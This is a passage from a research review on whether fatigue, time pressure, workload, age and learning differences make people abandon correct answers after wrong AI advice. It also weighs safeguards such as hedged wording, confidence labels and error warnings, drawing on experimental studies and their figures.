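By the last session the operators rated their sleepiness at 8 out of 9, yet they found as many targets as before and were no more likely to accept a wrong cue. The cues may not be the reason they kept finding targets. Nobody searched without cues at night, and rested operators found 79% of targets without them. In an earlier experiment by the same team, operators kept up their performance through the night with no cues. The tired sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden some harm from fatigue.

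Sleepiness affected the operators' confidence more than their performance. They stayed equally sure of the targets they found, but their confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5. The statistical evidence for this increase is only moderate. If it is real, sleepy people become a little surer of their mistakes, which makes it harder for them to know which answers to defend when a machine disagrees.

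Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust mainly to fatigue, because the operators didn't report feeling any more familiar with the cues. This explanation isn't very convincing, since seeing the software repeatedly circle rocks by mistake over three sessions could also have reduced their trust. Their lower trust didn't lead them to reject more cues.

### When there is nothing to check

Sleep loss made people rely more on advice in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016). Ninety-six students estimated the distances between pairs of European cities, saw another person's estimate, and then gave a final one. About half had been awake for 24 hours. These students gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for students who had slept.

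Most of the difference came from the weaker of two advisers, who the researchers said had ranked 52nd out of 100 people, while the other had ranked 7th. Sleepless students gave the weaker adviser a weight of 0.34, and rested students gave him 0.22. For the better adviser, the weights were 0.53 and 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of this extra deference was sensible. The sleepless students' first estimates were off by 52% on average, compared with 46% for the rested students, so the sleepless students probably had slightly more to gain from advice. With the better adviser's help, their final estimates were as accurate as everyone else's. But the weaker adviser was off by 55%, and relying on him more brought them no detectable benefit.

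The students using the life-support system could open a gauge to check whether the aid was right, but people estimating the distance from Dublin to Helsinki couldn't look it up. Perhaps sleepy people take more care when they can check an answer and accept more advice when they can't. That would fit both results, but it is only a guess, and the advisers in the distance task were supposedly human. If the same is true with chatbots, a sleep-deprived user might be misled less often than usual about a sum she can redo and more often about a date she can't confirm.

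### Long hours and divided attention

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people tired from hours of mental work follow wrong AI advice more often. The sonar experiment comes close, since its sessions lasted well over an hour, but the operators' sleepiness was almost always the same at the end of a session as at the start.

The daytime students in the life-support experiment show that checking can decline without fatigue. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less during the session, although students didn't become sleepier during the day. Before that diagnosis, the aid had given them at least 36 correct ones. They had probably grown used to its being right, much as the bathtub students gave way most often to an advisor with a perfect record. In everyday life, long use and tiredness tend to go together, so it would be easy to blame tiredness for a decline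 in checking that comes from the aid's good record.

The evidence on divided attention is also limited. All the students in Skitka's flight simulator had to operate a joystick while the aid gave instructions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors without the joystick task. Interruptions made no detectable difference to the medical students' errors in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, but interruptions are brief, and a continuous second task might do more harm.

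### Time pressure

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made almost no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. Other researchers have found small effects, but not all in the same direction.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an initial answer, saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. They earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and for another third, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

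The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but it barely changed their accuracy. The time limit did more harm. People kept fewer of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and if they had also seen an explanation of its verdict, they accepted less of its correct advice. It seems more likely that hurrying made people worse at telling good advice from bad than that they all deferred to the AI, because deferring would have led them to accept more of its correct advice too. One participant did describe deferring, writing of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

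These changes were small. Haduong and Smith found that pressure had a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but not on how often people resisted wrong advice or accepted right advice. Participants hurried more than they had to, taking about 20 of their 30 seconds. In earlier research, people could spot fake reviews only 55% of the time, so many of the correct answers that participants abandoned were probably lucky guesses.

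A study of professionals doing a familiar task found a similar result. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI model. The experts had limited time for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

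According to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, the experts switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one after a wrong AI prediction 38 times, and corrected a wrong estimate 29 times. The 38 switches are about 7% of all the estimates they made with the AI. This percentage understates how often they gave way to a wrong prediction, because the total includes the many images on which the AI was right or their first estimate was wrong. But some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI.

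Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it seems to have left the experts who switched further from the truth. They moved about 65% of the way to the AI's figure, compared with 58% when they had more time. This difference is tentative because there were only 38 cases across the two conditions. Across all the images, including those where the AI was right, the experts relied on it significantly more when time was short.

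Rosbach and colleagues also cite older experiments with conflicting results. People depended more on automation under time pressure in one and less in another. Both effects are plausible, because reading and weighing a machine's advice also takes time, and someone in a great hurry may stick with her first answer.

### Hard decisions

The strongest effect comes from decisions that are hard in themselves. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024), 34 people identified objects in blurred and noisy pictures, choosing from four options. They answered alone, then saw the choice of an AI system that was right 80% of the time, and answered again. The researchers used electrical activity recorded from participants' scalps to sort each person's decisions by high or low mental workload.

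People's odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth as high on high-workload decisions as on low-workload ones. They were no more likely to accept correct advice, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. Zhang and colleagues describe them as more erratic in judging when to switch answers.

The figure of a tenth overstates how many correct answers people lost. The researchers also counted switching from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer as overreliance, but they left out people who kept a wrong answer after wrong advice. More people start out wrong on hard pictures, which lowers the score even if those who start out right keep their answers just as often.

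It also makes sense to defer more on a picture you can barely make out. People were much less accurate than the AI on the hard pictures, and even with its help, they would have scored higher by always taking its advice. The experiment suggests that the difficulty of the question can matter a great deal even when people are wide awake. But because the workload came from the pictures, it provides little evidence about exhausted people looking at clear ones.

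### When using AI is what tires people

Working with AI could also cause tiredness. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports on a 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had been mentally fatigued by using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. Workers who used several tools or supervised several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little help) were most at risk. Using AI to take over repetitive work could reduce the problem.

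If supervising AI wears people out, the people who supervise it most could be the least able to notice its mistakes. The survey didn't test this. It asked whether people had *ever* felt this kind of fatigue, and the question named AI as the cause, so someone with a demanding job and poor sleep might well have said yes. The researchers link the fatigue to more errors at work, but a survey can't show which came first. Boston Consulting Group sells companies advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

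### Fatigue from illness

Many people with multiple sclerosis or long COVID have mental fatigue that lasts for months or years. No study appears to have directly tested whether this fatigue makes them more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers, or to give up correct answers of their own.

The sleep experiments are a poor substitute because they kept people awake for only one night, and Häusser and colleagues excluded anyone with chronic sleep problems. The cause of sleep loss may matter as well as the amount, since people who were voluntarily short of sleep took more risks than the comparison groups, including people with insomnia.

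The sleepless students who caught the aid's error could make an extra effort because they only had to keep it up for one night. Someone who is ill can't make that effort for every question she asks, and in chronic fatigue syndrome it can make symptoms worse. If her illness also affects her working memory, as ageing can, she may find it harder to remember her own answer while she reads the chatbot's. But she may also have learned to save difficult decisions for her better hours, which the students had no reason to practise.

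## Are older users and users with learning differences more easily misled?

In some experiments, older people rely on faulty machines more than younger people do, but in others they don't. They might be easier to mislead because they often have weaker working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), but in surveys they are usually warier of AI. Most of the relevant evidence on people with learning differences comes from schools and police interviews, and it is unclear how much of it applies to chatbots.

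### Older people and faulty aids

*A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, by Ho, Kiff and colleagues, reports an experiment in which older people relied more than younger people on a faulty computer aid. The computer told participants which imaginary medicines to take, when, and in what dose, but it sometimes missed a dose or gave the wrong amount. Older participants trusted it more, and they were more likely to skip a dose when it failed to remind them and to take the wrong amount when it told them to. Participants made these errors more often when the computer was highly reliable, but they still made them frequently when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

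The older participants checked on the computer more than the younger ones did, so they weren't careless. Ho and colleagues think working memory explains this. Someone who can't keep the schedule in mind has nothing to compare an instruction with, so she must keep looking things up, and each check adds to her workload. If that is right, many of these participants had no correct belief to give up, because they had already forgotten the schedule when the computer made its mistake. An imaginary schedule is also much harder to remember than tablets a person has taken every morning for ten years.

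A direct test found little support for the working-memory explanation. In *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016), 46 undergraduates and 44 people aged 65 to 75 looked for the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a grid while also watching for a radio call sign. They had help from an automated aid that was right 80% of the time. The older participants were no more complacent than the students, meaning that they were no worse at monitoring and checking the aid, and working-memory scores didn't predict complacency. Leidheiser points out that this doesn't rule out a role for working memory. The grid was on the screen, so participants could check the aid without remembering much, which they couldn't do with a medicine schedule.

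Differences in workload might explain why the results differ. Ho and colleagues found that older people relied more on automation in experiments that kept them very busy, such as a flight simulation with three tasks at once, but not in experiments with only one or two tasks. Leidheiser's participants had two tasks, so his result fits this pattern. But Ho and colleagues drew on only four experiments, too few to support their conclusion that age differences appear only under a high workload.

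Age also made no difference in *The Effect of Age and Advice Accuracy on Compliance with Decision Support* (Vallance, 2003). Forty-eight people chose which of four grey circles stood out most from the background, with advice from a computer assistant. Both age groups followed the assistant less when it was less accurate. However, the "older" group started at age 41, so this result is weak evidence about people in their seventies.

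Whether people learn from a machine's mistakes also matters. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched three machines, one of which caused 60% of the faults. With experience, younger people began to check that machine more often, but older people didn't. Older users might likewise keep trusting a chatbot on a subject it often gets wrong. But in another experiment they describe, whether an aid was right 80% or 60% of the time affected older people's trust more than younger people's. So older people may notice that a machine is unreliable without changing how they check it.

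Research on human advisers is just as mixed. *The weight of advice in older age*, by Ebner, Moustafa and colleagues, found that people aged 62 to 84 were more likely than young adults to adjust their estimates after advice from an expert, and especially after advice from a novice. That is a bad sign, because a novice's advice is usually worth less. But *Older adults' decision-making following bad advice* found that older people responded to bad advice no differently from younger people. Participants chose cards from several decks, some of which lose money in the long run, and some participants were advised to choose a losing deck. The older players made worse choices on average, so someone who saw only their final results could easily have concluded that they were more gullible.

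### When a chatbot argues with older people

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how 130 people in Japan, 56 students and 74 adults aged 65 to 83, reacted to a chatbot that contradicted them. Each participant judged two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first, pulling a switch diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their choices, read the argument aloud, and judged again.

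Older participants reversed about 40% of their judgments and younger ones about 28%. This difference could be due to chance, though the older participants' judgments on the switch dilemma shifted significantly more when measured on a finer scale. In the footbridge dilemma, older participants who reversed their judgments had lower scores on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't. This pattern did not appear for the switch dilemma or among the students.

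The dilemmas in this experiment have no correct answer, so nobody gave one up, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument can be a sign of open-mindedness. An experimenter also reminded each participant of their first answer before showing them the argument, so some may have changed their answers out of politeness. No group judged the dilemmas twice without hearing an argument, so the experiment doesn't show how often people change their minds anyway. Only 12% of the older participants had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the students, so unfamiliarity with the technology could explain the difference as well as age could.

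By contrast, *Algorithm, expert, or both?* reports that older people were less likely to change their decision after AI advice, by 0.36 percentage points per year of age. If that trend is steady, a 60-year-old would be about 11 percentage points less likely than a 30-year-old to do so.

### What older people say about AI

Surveys generally find older people sceptical of AI. *Older Adults' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust in AI advice declined with age in a survey of 1,008 American adults. Only 36% of older respondents considered AI a valid source of advice, and almost as many didn't trust it at all to give good advice. In a February 2025 poll of 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97, reported in Gavin's *Older adults and AI*, 4% had a lot of trust in AI-generated information and 47% had little or none.

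Half of the people in that poll weren't confident that they could tell when AI information was wrong. Their doubt may be realistic rather than a sign of low self-trust, since participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were bad at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The poll didn't test whether the confident half were any better at this, and it didn't include younger people for comparison.

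Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 American adults a simulated chatbot's answers to 20 questions about cooking, careers, travel, health and medicines. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least overall. But trust in individual answers didn't simply rise or fall with age. The youngest group and the oldest, aged 58 to 77, gave lower accuracy ratings than average, while people in between gave higher ones. Everyone in the study had used voice technology before, which would have excluded some of the most reluctant older people. The participants also only rated answers and didn't have to act on them.

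In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between surveys and experiments. In experiments, older people tend to trust driving aids too much, but in one survey, 41% of them were very concerned about riding in fully self-driving cars, compared with 21% of younger adults. The experiments and surveys concerned different technologies, and almost nobody in the surveys could have ridden in a fully self-driving car. Someone may dislike the idea of AI and still follow a particular device that has been right so far.

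The older people who use chatbots may also differ from those who don't. In the poll that Gavin reports, people who had used AI were more likely to have some trust in it. A survey of all older people therefore includes many sceptics who don't use chatbots and so aren't misled by them. In the MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it an open question how too much and too little trust in AI vary with age.

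### Doubting one's own memory

Memory self-efficacy is a person's belief in their own ability to remember things. If older people have less of it, they might give up a correct memory more easily. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar effect for automation in general, where age-related changes may reduce people's confidence in their own performance and lead them to let the computer take charge.

Research by the psychologist Dayna Touron offers some support. According to The Team W's *As People Age, They Become Less Confident About Their Own Memories*, Touron found that older people's memory often declines less than people assume, but that older people lack confidence in it. When people learned a new route with a GPS device, older adults kept using it much longer than younger ones, although they hadn't taken longer to memorise the route. They seem to have trusted their memory less than they could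 have, which the studies of drivers' spatial memory couldn't show. But the device gave correct directions, so relying on it did them little harm. It would have led them astray if it had told them to turn left when they correctly remembered turning right.

Honeywell, an engineering company, installed an experimental monitoring system in the homes of eleven older people. One woman took her medicine slightly too early for the system to count it, and the system later mistakenly reminded her to take it. She correctly remembered that she already had, but someone with less faith in her own memory might have taken a second dose.

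Low confidence in a particular answer makes people easier to sway. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people were about half a percentage point more likely to change their decision for each point lower their confidence was on a 100-point scale. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, less confident people were more likely to reverse their judgment on the switch dilemma. But the older participants in that study tended to change their minds more than the students despite being more confident in their judgments, so low confidence can't explain the difference. Those were moral judgments, though, and a person can be confident in those while doubting her memory.

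In eyewitness experiments, older people tend to accept more false details from misleading questions than younger people do. This may be because they doubt what they remember, remember less of the event, or forget whether a detail came from the event or from the question. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare older people who remember an event equally well but differ in how much they trust their memory.

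### Warnings for older users in China

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested whether small additions to a chatbot's screen would encourage older people to check its answers. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and the other about sleep and tiredness. Half also saw source labels and a short note under each answer. The note warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and recommended checking authoritative sources.

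People who saw the additions scored 4.72 on a 7-point scale for their intention to check the answers, compared with 4.41 for the others. They were about as willing as the others to follow the advice and understood the answers equally well.

People who intend to check an answer may not do so. The researchers' closest measure of checking was whether participants opened a panel of source information offered after each answer. Of those who saw the additions, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others, but after adjustment for differences between the groups, this gap could have been due to chance. Yu and colleagues treat opening the panel as a sign of curiosity, not of real verification.

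The chatbot's answers also contained no mistakes, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning would protect anyone from a wrong answer. People who saw the warning rated these correct answers as slightly less trustworthy. If a warning lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike, it could replace some overreliance with underreliance. The source labels, such as "authoritative source A", didn't identify any real source, and in everyday use a label like that could make a false answer look better supported than it is.

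### Four conditions that affect learning differently

The term "learning differences" often covers several conditions, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect on how someone deals with a wrong answer.

- Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading words accurately and fluently, and with spelling.
- Dyscalculia is a lasting difficulty with understanding numbers and doing arithmetic.
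- Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) involves inattention, impulsiveness or restlessness severe enough to disrupt everyday life. It often affects learning, but doctors don't classify it as a learning disorder.
- Intellectual disability involves significant limits in both reasoning and everyday skills, starting in childhood. In Britain, people usually call it a "learning disability", a term that Americans often use for dyslexia and dyscalculia.

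A person with dyscalculia would probably notice fewer of a calculator's wrong results, since students with stronger number skills were more likely to become suspicious in the experiments by LaCour and colleagues. But she also has more reason to trust the tool. If she gets 60% of sums right alone and a chatbot gets 95% right, then by the formula for disagreements she has only about a 7% chance of being right when their answers differ. It makes sense for her to accept the chatbot's answer, even though she will occasionally give up a correct one.

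Dyslexia doesn't make someone worse at history or cookery, so any extra risk of being misled about those subjects would come from low confidence rather than low ability. Students with dyslexia and similar difficulties tend to have a lower academic self-concept (their view of how good they are at schoolwork) than their classmates, though the gap in their overall sense of self-worth is smaller.

Suppose a woman with dyslexia gets 90% of history questions right, but years of bad marks for spelling have convinced her that she gets only 70% right. If she uses a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, she should keep her own answer whenever they disagree. But she believes the chatbot is more accurate than she is, so she switches to its answer. Over a hundred questions, she would correct eight errors and lose eighteen correct answers, and her score would fall from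 90 to 80. This example illustrates how low academic self-concept could do harm, but it doesn't show that people with dyslexia behave this way.

ADHD could have the opposite effect. Many children with ADHD overestimate their abilities compared with teacher ratings or test results. If adults with ADHD do the same when using chatbots, some may reject correct advice more often than other people. Others may accept wrong advice because they find checking it tedious.

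### Saying yes under questioning

Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes to a question regardless of what it asks. In interviews with people who have intellectual disabilities, researchers check for it by asking opposite questions at different times, such as whether someone is usually happy and whether she is usually sad. Some people say yes to both. The wording seems to cause part of this, because people say yes more often when a question is complicated or unclear. Offering a choice between two options or pictures can help. Someone who says yes to a confusing question may not have changed any belief.

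Gísli Gudjonsson, who helped describe memory distrust, developed a test of suggestibility that resembles an argument with a chatbot. A person hears a short story and answers questions about it, many of them misleading. The interviewer then tells her firmly that she has made mistakes and asks all the questions again. The test separately measures how many misleading suggestions she accepted at first and how many answers she changed under pressure.

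On average, people with intellectual disabilities accept more of the misleading suggestions than other people do, partly because they remember less of the story. The results are less consistent for changing answers under pressure, which is closer to what happens when a chatbot confidently contradicts someone.

A chatbot also has much less power over people than a police officer or a care manager does. Someone who agrees with a professional to avoid trouble may feel free to ignore a chatbot. But a person who is used to being corrected may treat a firm correction as settling the matter, whoever it comes from. The interview research shows that both reactions are worth testing for, but it can't show which is more common.

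### How neurodivergent people use chatbots

"Neurodivergent" is a broad term for people with conditions such as ADHD, autism and dyslexia. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes how these users turn to language models to break tasks into steps, manage their emotions and communicate. They often complain that the answers come in dense paragraphs and leave too much to infer. Some write standing instructions that describe their condition and explain how the model should set out its replies.

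Earlier research offers two explanations that lead to opposite predictions about whether readers with dyslexia will accept more wrong answers when the text is dense. One is that people accept answers to save effort, which suggests these readers would accept more, because reading closely takes them more effort. The other is that people believe answers that read smoothly, which suggests they would accept fewer, because dense text is harder for them to read. Having an answer read aloud would make it easier to take in, but might also make it more convincing. Cohn and colleagues found that people rated answers as slightly more accurate when a voice read them out, though the study wasn't about dyslexia.

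*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes autistic people who use ChatGPT to start tasks, to cope when they feel overwhelmed, and to translate between their own way of communicating and other people's. These translations are difficult to check. A user can redo a sum she doubts, but if a chatbot tells her that a colleague's friendly email was sarcastic, she may have no safe way to find out. She could give up a correct reading of the email and never learn that she was right.

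The same users found that ChatGPT helped them put their experiences into words, and some went from feeling defective to feeling understood. That change is nearly the opposite of losing self-trust. Feeling understood can still mislead someone if the chatbot is only agreeing with her, but many of these users had apparently been told for years that their way of thinking was wrong, so some agreement may have been overdue.

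These studies describe what people use chatbots for and what they like or dislike about them. They don't measure how often people check the answers or what happens to a correct belief when the chatbot contradicts it.

A direct test would study each condition separately. Researchers could run the standard before-and-after experiment using mistakes that an ordinary chatbot made, on subjects that participants know well. A comparison group without the condition should have similar initial accuracy, so that differences in how often people switch answers don't just reflect differences in knowledge. Some participants in each group should answer twice without advice, as a baseline.

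The researchers should also vary the format of the advice. If people with dyslexia gave up more correct answers only when the advice was long, the problem would be the amount of text, and shorter answers might solve it. The researchers should ask people with intellectual disabilities to choose between answers, because the question "Is the chatbot right?" invites a yes. They should also count how many wrong answers people correct with the chatbot's help, since a group could give up more correct answers than other groups and still end up with more correct answers than it started with.

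### Protection without condescension

People in these groups may have more to gain from AI than most users. In the poll that Gavin reports, 80% of older people who had used a voice assistant in the past year said it helped them to live independently and safely at home. A person who struggles to read a letter from her landlord may get a rough explanation from a chatbot within seconds, when otherwise she would have to wait for a relative or leave the letter unread. The chatbot's explanation could be wrong, but a relative's could be too, and she might lose her flat if the letter goes unread.

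Special protection can also be insulting. A chatbot that added warnings whenever it learned that a user was 70 or had ADHD would treat her as gullible because of her age or diagnosis. The evidence on age is far too mixed to justify that. The warnings would also give people a reason to hide a condition when mentioning it could get them clearer answers. And they could make a capable person doubt her own judgment, which is the harm they were meant to prevent.

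This objection is weaker for help that people choose themselves, such as telling a chatbot to use short sentences, and for features that everyone gets, such as a clear way to see where an answer came from. Some people with intellectual disabilities may want more help, perhaps including a trusted person to discuss important answers with, but they should have a say in when that happens.

Honeywell's system took a fairly respectful approach to medicines, giving people time to remember a dose themselves and telephoning only if they seemed to have forgotten. When the researchers switched off the reminders for two weeks, the people who had responded well to this approach tended to keep managing their medicines themselves, though there were too few of them to be sure the system was the reason.

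## Which safeguards help people keep a correct answer?

A safeguard that makes people reject more wrong advice can lower their accuracy, because it may make them reject right advice too. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions, and its users accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They score 80, from the 72 right answers they accept and the 8 wrong ones they reject. A warning then makes them 15 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. They now accept 60 right answers and reject 11 wrong ones, so their score falls to 71.

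If the machine is right a share a of the time, the effect of a safeguard is:

change in score = (1 − a) × extra wrong advice rejected − a × extra right advice rejected

When an AI is right 80% of the time, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. If a safeguard makes people reject right advice one percentage point more often, it must also make them reject wrong advice more than four points more often to improve their accuracy overall. In many experiments the AI is wrong half the time, so anything more than one point is enough. A safeguard can therefore improve people's accuracy in an experiment and still reduce it when they use an accurate chatbot.

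The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad, but some errors in drug doses are worse than others. It also assumes that people who reject a wrong answer end up with the right one. That is true when there are only two options, but with more, a person needs a correct answer of her own to go back to.

### Wording that admits doubt

Readers tend to take an unhedged statement as confident, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. An obvious remedy is to have chatbots express uncertainty.

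In the clearest test of this, 404 Americans answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on only four of the questions. One of these groups saw no hedged answers. In another, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the last, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

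| What people saw | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

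Across all eight questions, first-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system again, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers".

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. Within the first-person group, hedges raised scores by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 3.0 when it was right. At those rates, random hedges would raise scores overall only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is about 57%. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers should do much better, but that requires a model that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

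Hedging also didn't make people as accurate as those who had no AI. People without AI reported searching the web for about 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, so the experiment is better evidence of whether people check answers than of whether they hold on to something they already know.

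Later work suggests the form of the hedge matters a lot. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking the uncertainty of each relationship an answer described made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking.

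A bigger obstacle is that models don't hedge much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites Jackson and colleagues' finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when the situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. People may therefore get the fewest hedges when they most need them. Some of this research is from 2023, and extra training has since made models' hedging better calibrated in at least one experiment.

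### Confidence labels, visible reasoning and silence

A chatbot's developer could also display a confidence rating beside each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a single chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sun. Many of the screenshots marked the chatbot's confidence as high or low, in words or as a percentage (85% or 30%).

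In Warren and colleagues' study, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, so even the low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale. Whether the answer was right made a similarly small difference. Once people learned whether it was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust. The study measured people's impressions of somebody else's conversation, and nobody had to choose between the chatbot's answer and their own.

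They also interviewed eight AI users, who had very different ideas of what "85% confident" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, which would give her less reason to check it herself ("So I wouldn't need to do that").

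A confidence label might work better if people knew what accuracy rate it stood for and that rate was correct. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students, who chose between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle on a mission. An automated aid recommended one of the plans and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the students could also see how the aid had scored each plan. About half of the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that this meant it was right 90% or 60% of the time, which was accurate.

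| What the aid showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 85% | 72% |
| Recommendation and reasoning | 91% | 73% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 87% | 72% |
| All three | 91% | 73% |

Seeing the reasoning behind advice helped people accept good advice, and they decided faster. It did not help them reject bad advice, which they need to do to keep a correct answer.

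Confidence information had no overall effect, though the students did use it. When the aid was somewhat confident rather than highly confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice (74% against 64%) but also accepted less of its right advice (87% against 91%). There was also little room for improvement, since the students had been right in about 83% of their practice missions without any aid. Even if they had accepted every highly confident recommendation, they would have got only about one more mission in a hundred right. Confidence information might help more when people know less. The same paper cites an experiment in which confidence information made pilots less prone to automation bias in icy conditions, although many of them reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

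In the 2026 trial of nudges for doctors using ChatGPT-5.1, all 72 physicians had been trained in AI. The nudge group saw an "accuracy anchor", a figure for how often the model is right, and a colour-coded confidence signal for each recommendation. They scored higher than the other doctors. Because they got both nudges together, the trial can't show which one helped, and their higher scores could come from accepting more correct advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both. The colours also have to track real errors, so a developer couldn't base them only on the confidence a model states, such as 94%.

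A chatbot that declines to answer can't talk anyone out of a correct belief, but it also withholds some right answers. In the autumn 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon declined more often than Claude Fable 5.1 and gave about 17 fewer wrong answers and about 9 fewer right ones per hundred questions. That seems better for someone who would believe whatever the chatbot told her. But the test only assessed models, and researchers don't seem to have measured how many correct beliefs people keep when a chatbot declines more often.

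### Warnings

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments on warnings like this. Participants classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. In the assisted part of the task, they saw the AI's advice together with each image, and the advice was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples. The task was easy, and people who had no AI were wrong on only 4% of those 10 samples.

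In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. The first group misclassified 13% of the critical samples, the second 20% and the third 29%. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance, though it fits a lot of research showing that people react more strongly to a failure rate than to the equivalent success rate. The group told the error rate did significantly better only than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted samples.

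The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In the second experiment, the warning cut errors on the critical samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, which used the same warning and task, errors were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These results are too inconsistent to justify relying on a warning as the main safeguard.

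In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic mistake on 24% of the critical samples after it was switched off. The rate was 15% for people who had seen the warning and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the two groups that had used the AI, and they didn't differ significantly.

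The warnings didn't make people reject more correct advice, but the task was so easy that people seldom went wrong when the AI was right. A harder task is a better test of whether warnings have this effect. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort abstract shapes or tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The participants first did this alone, then at least a day later sorted the same images with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The researchers told some of them to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice.

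| | Told to be sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a right answer after wrong advice | 34% | 35% |
| Switched from a wrong answer after right advice | 74% | 74% |

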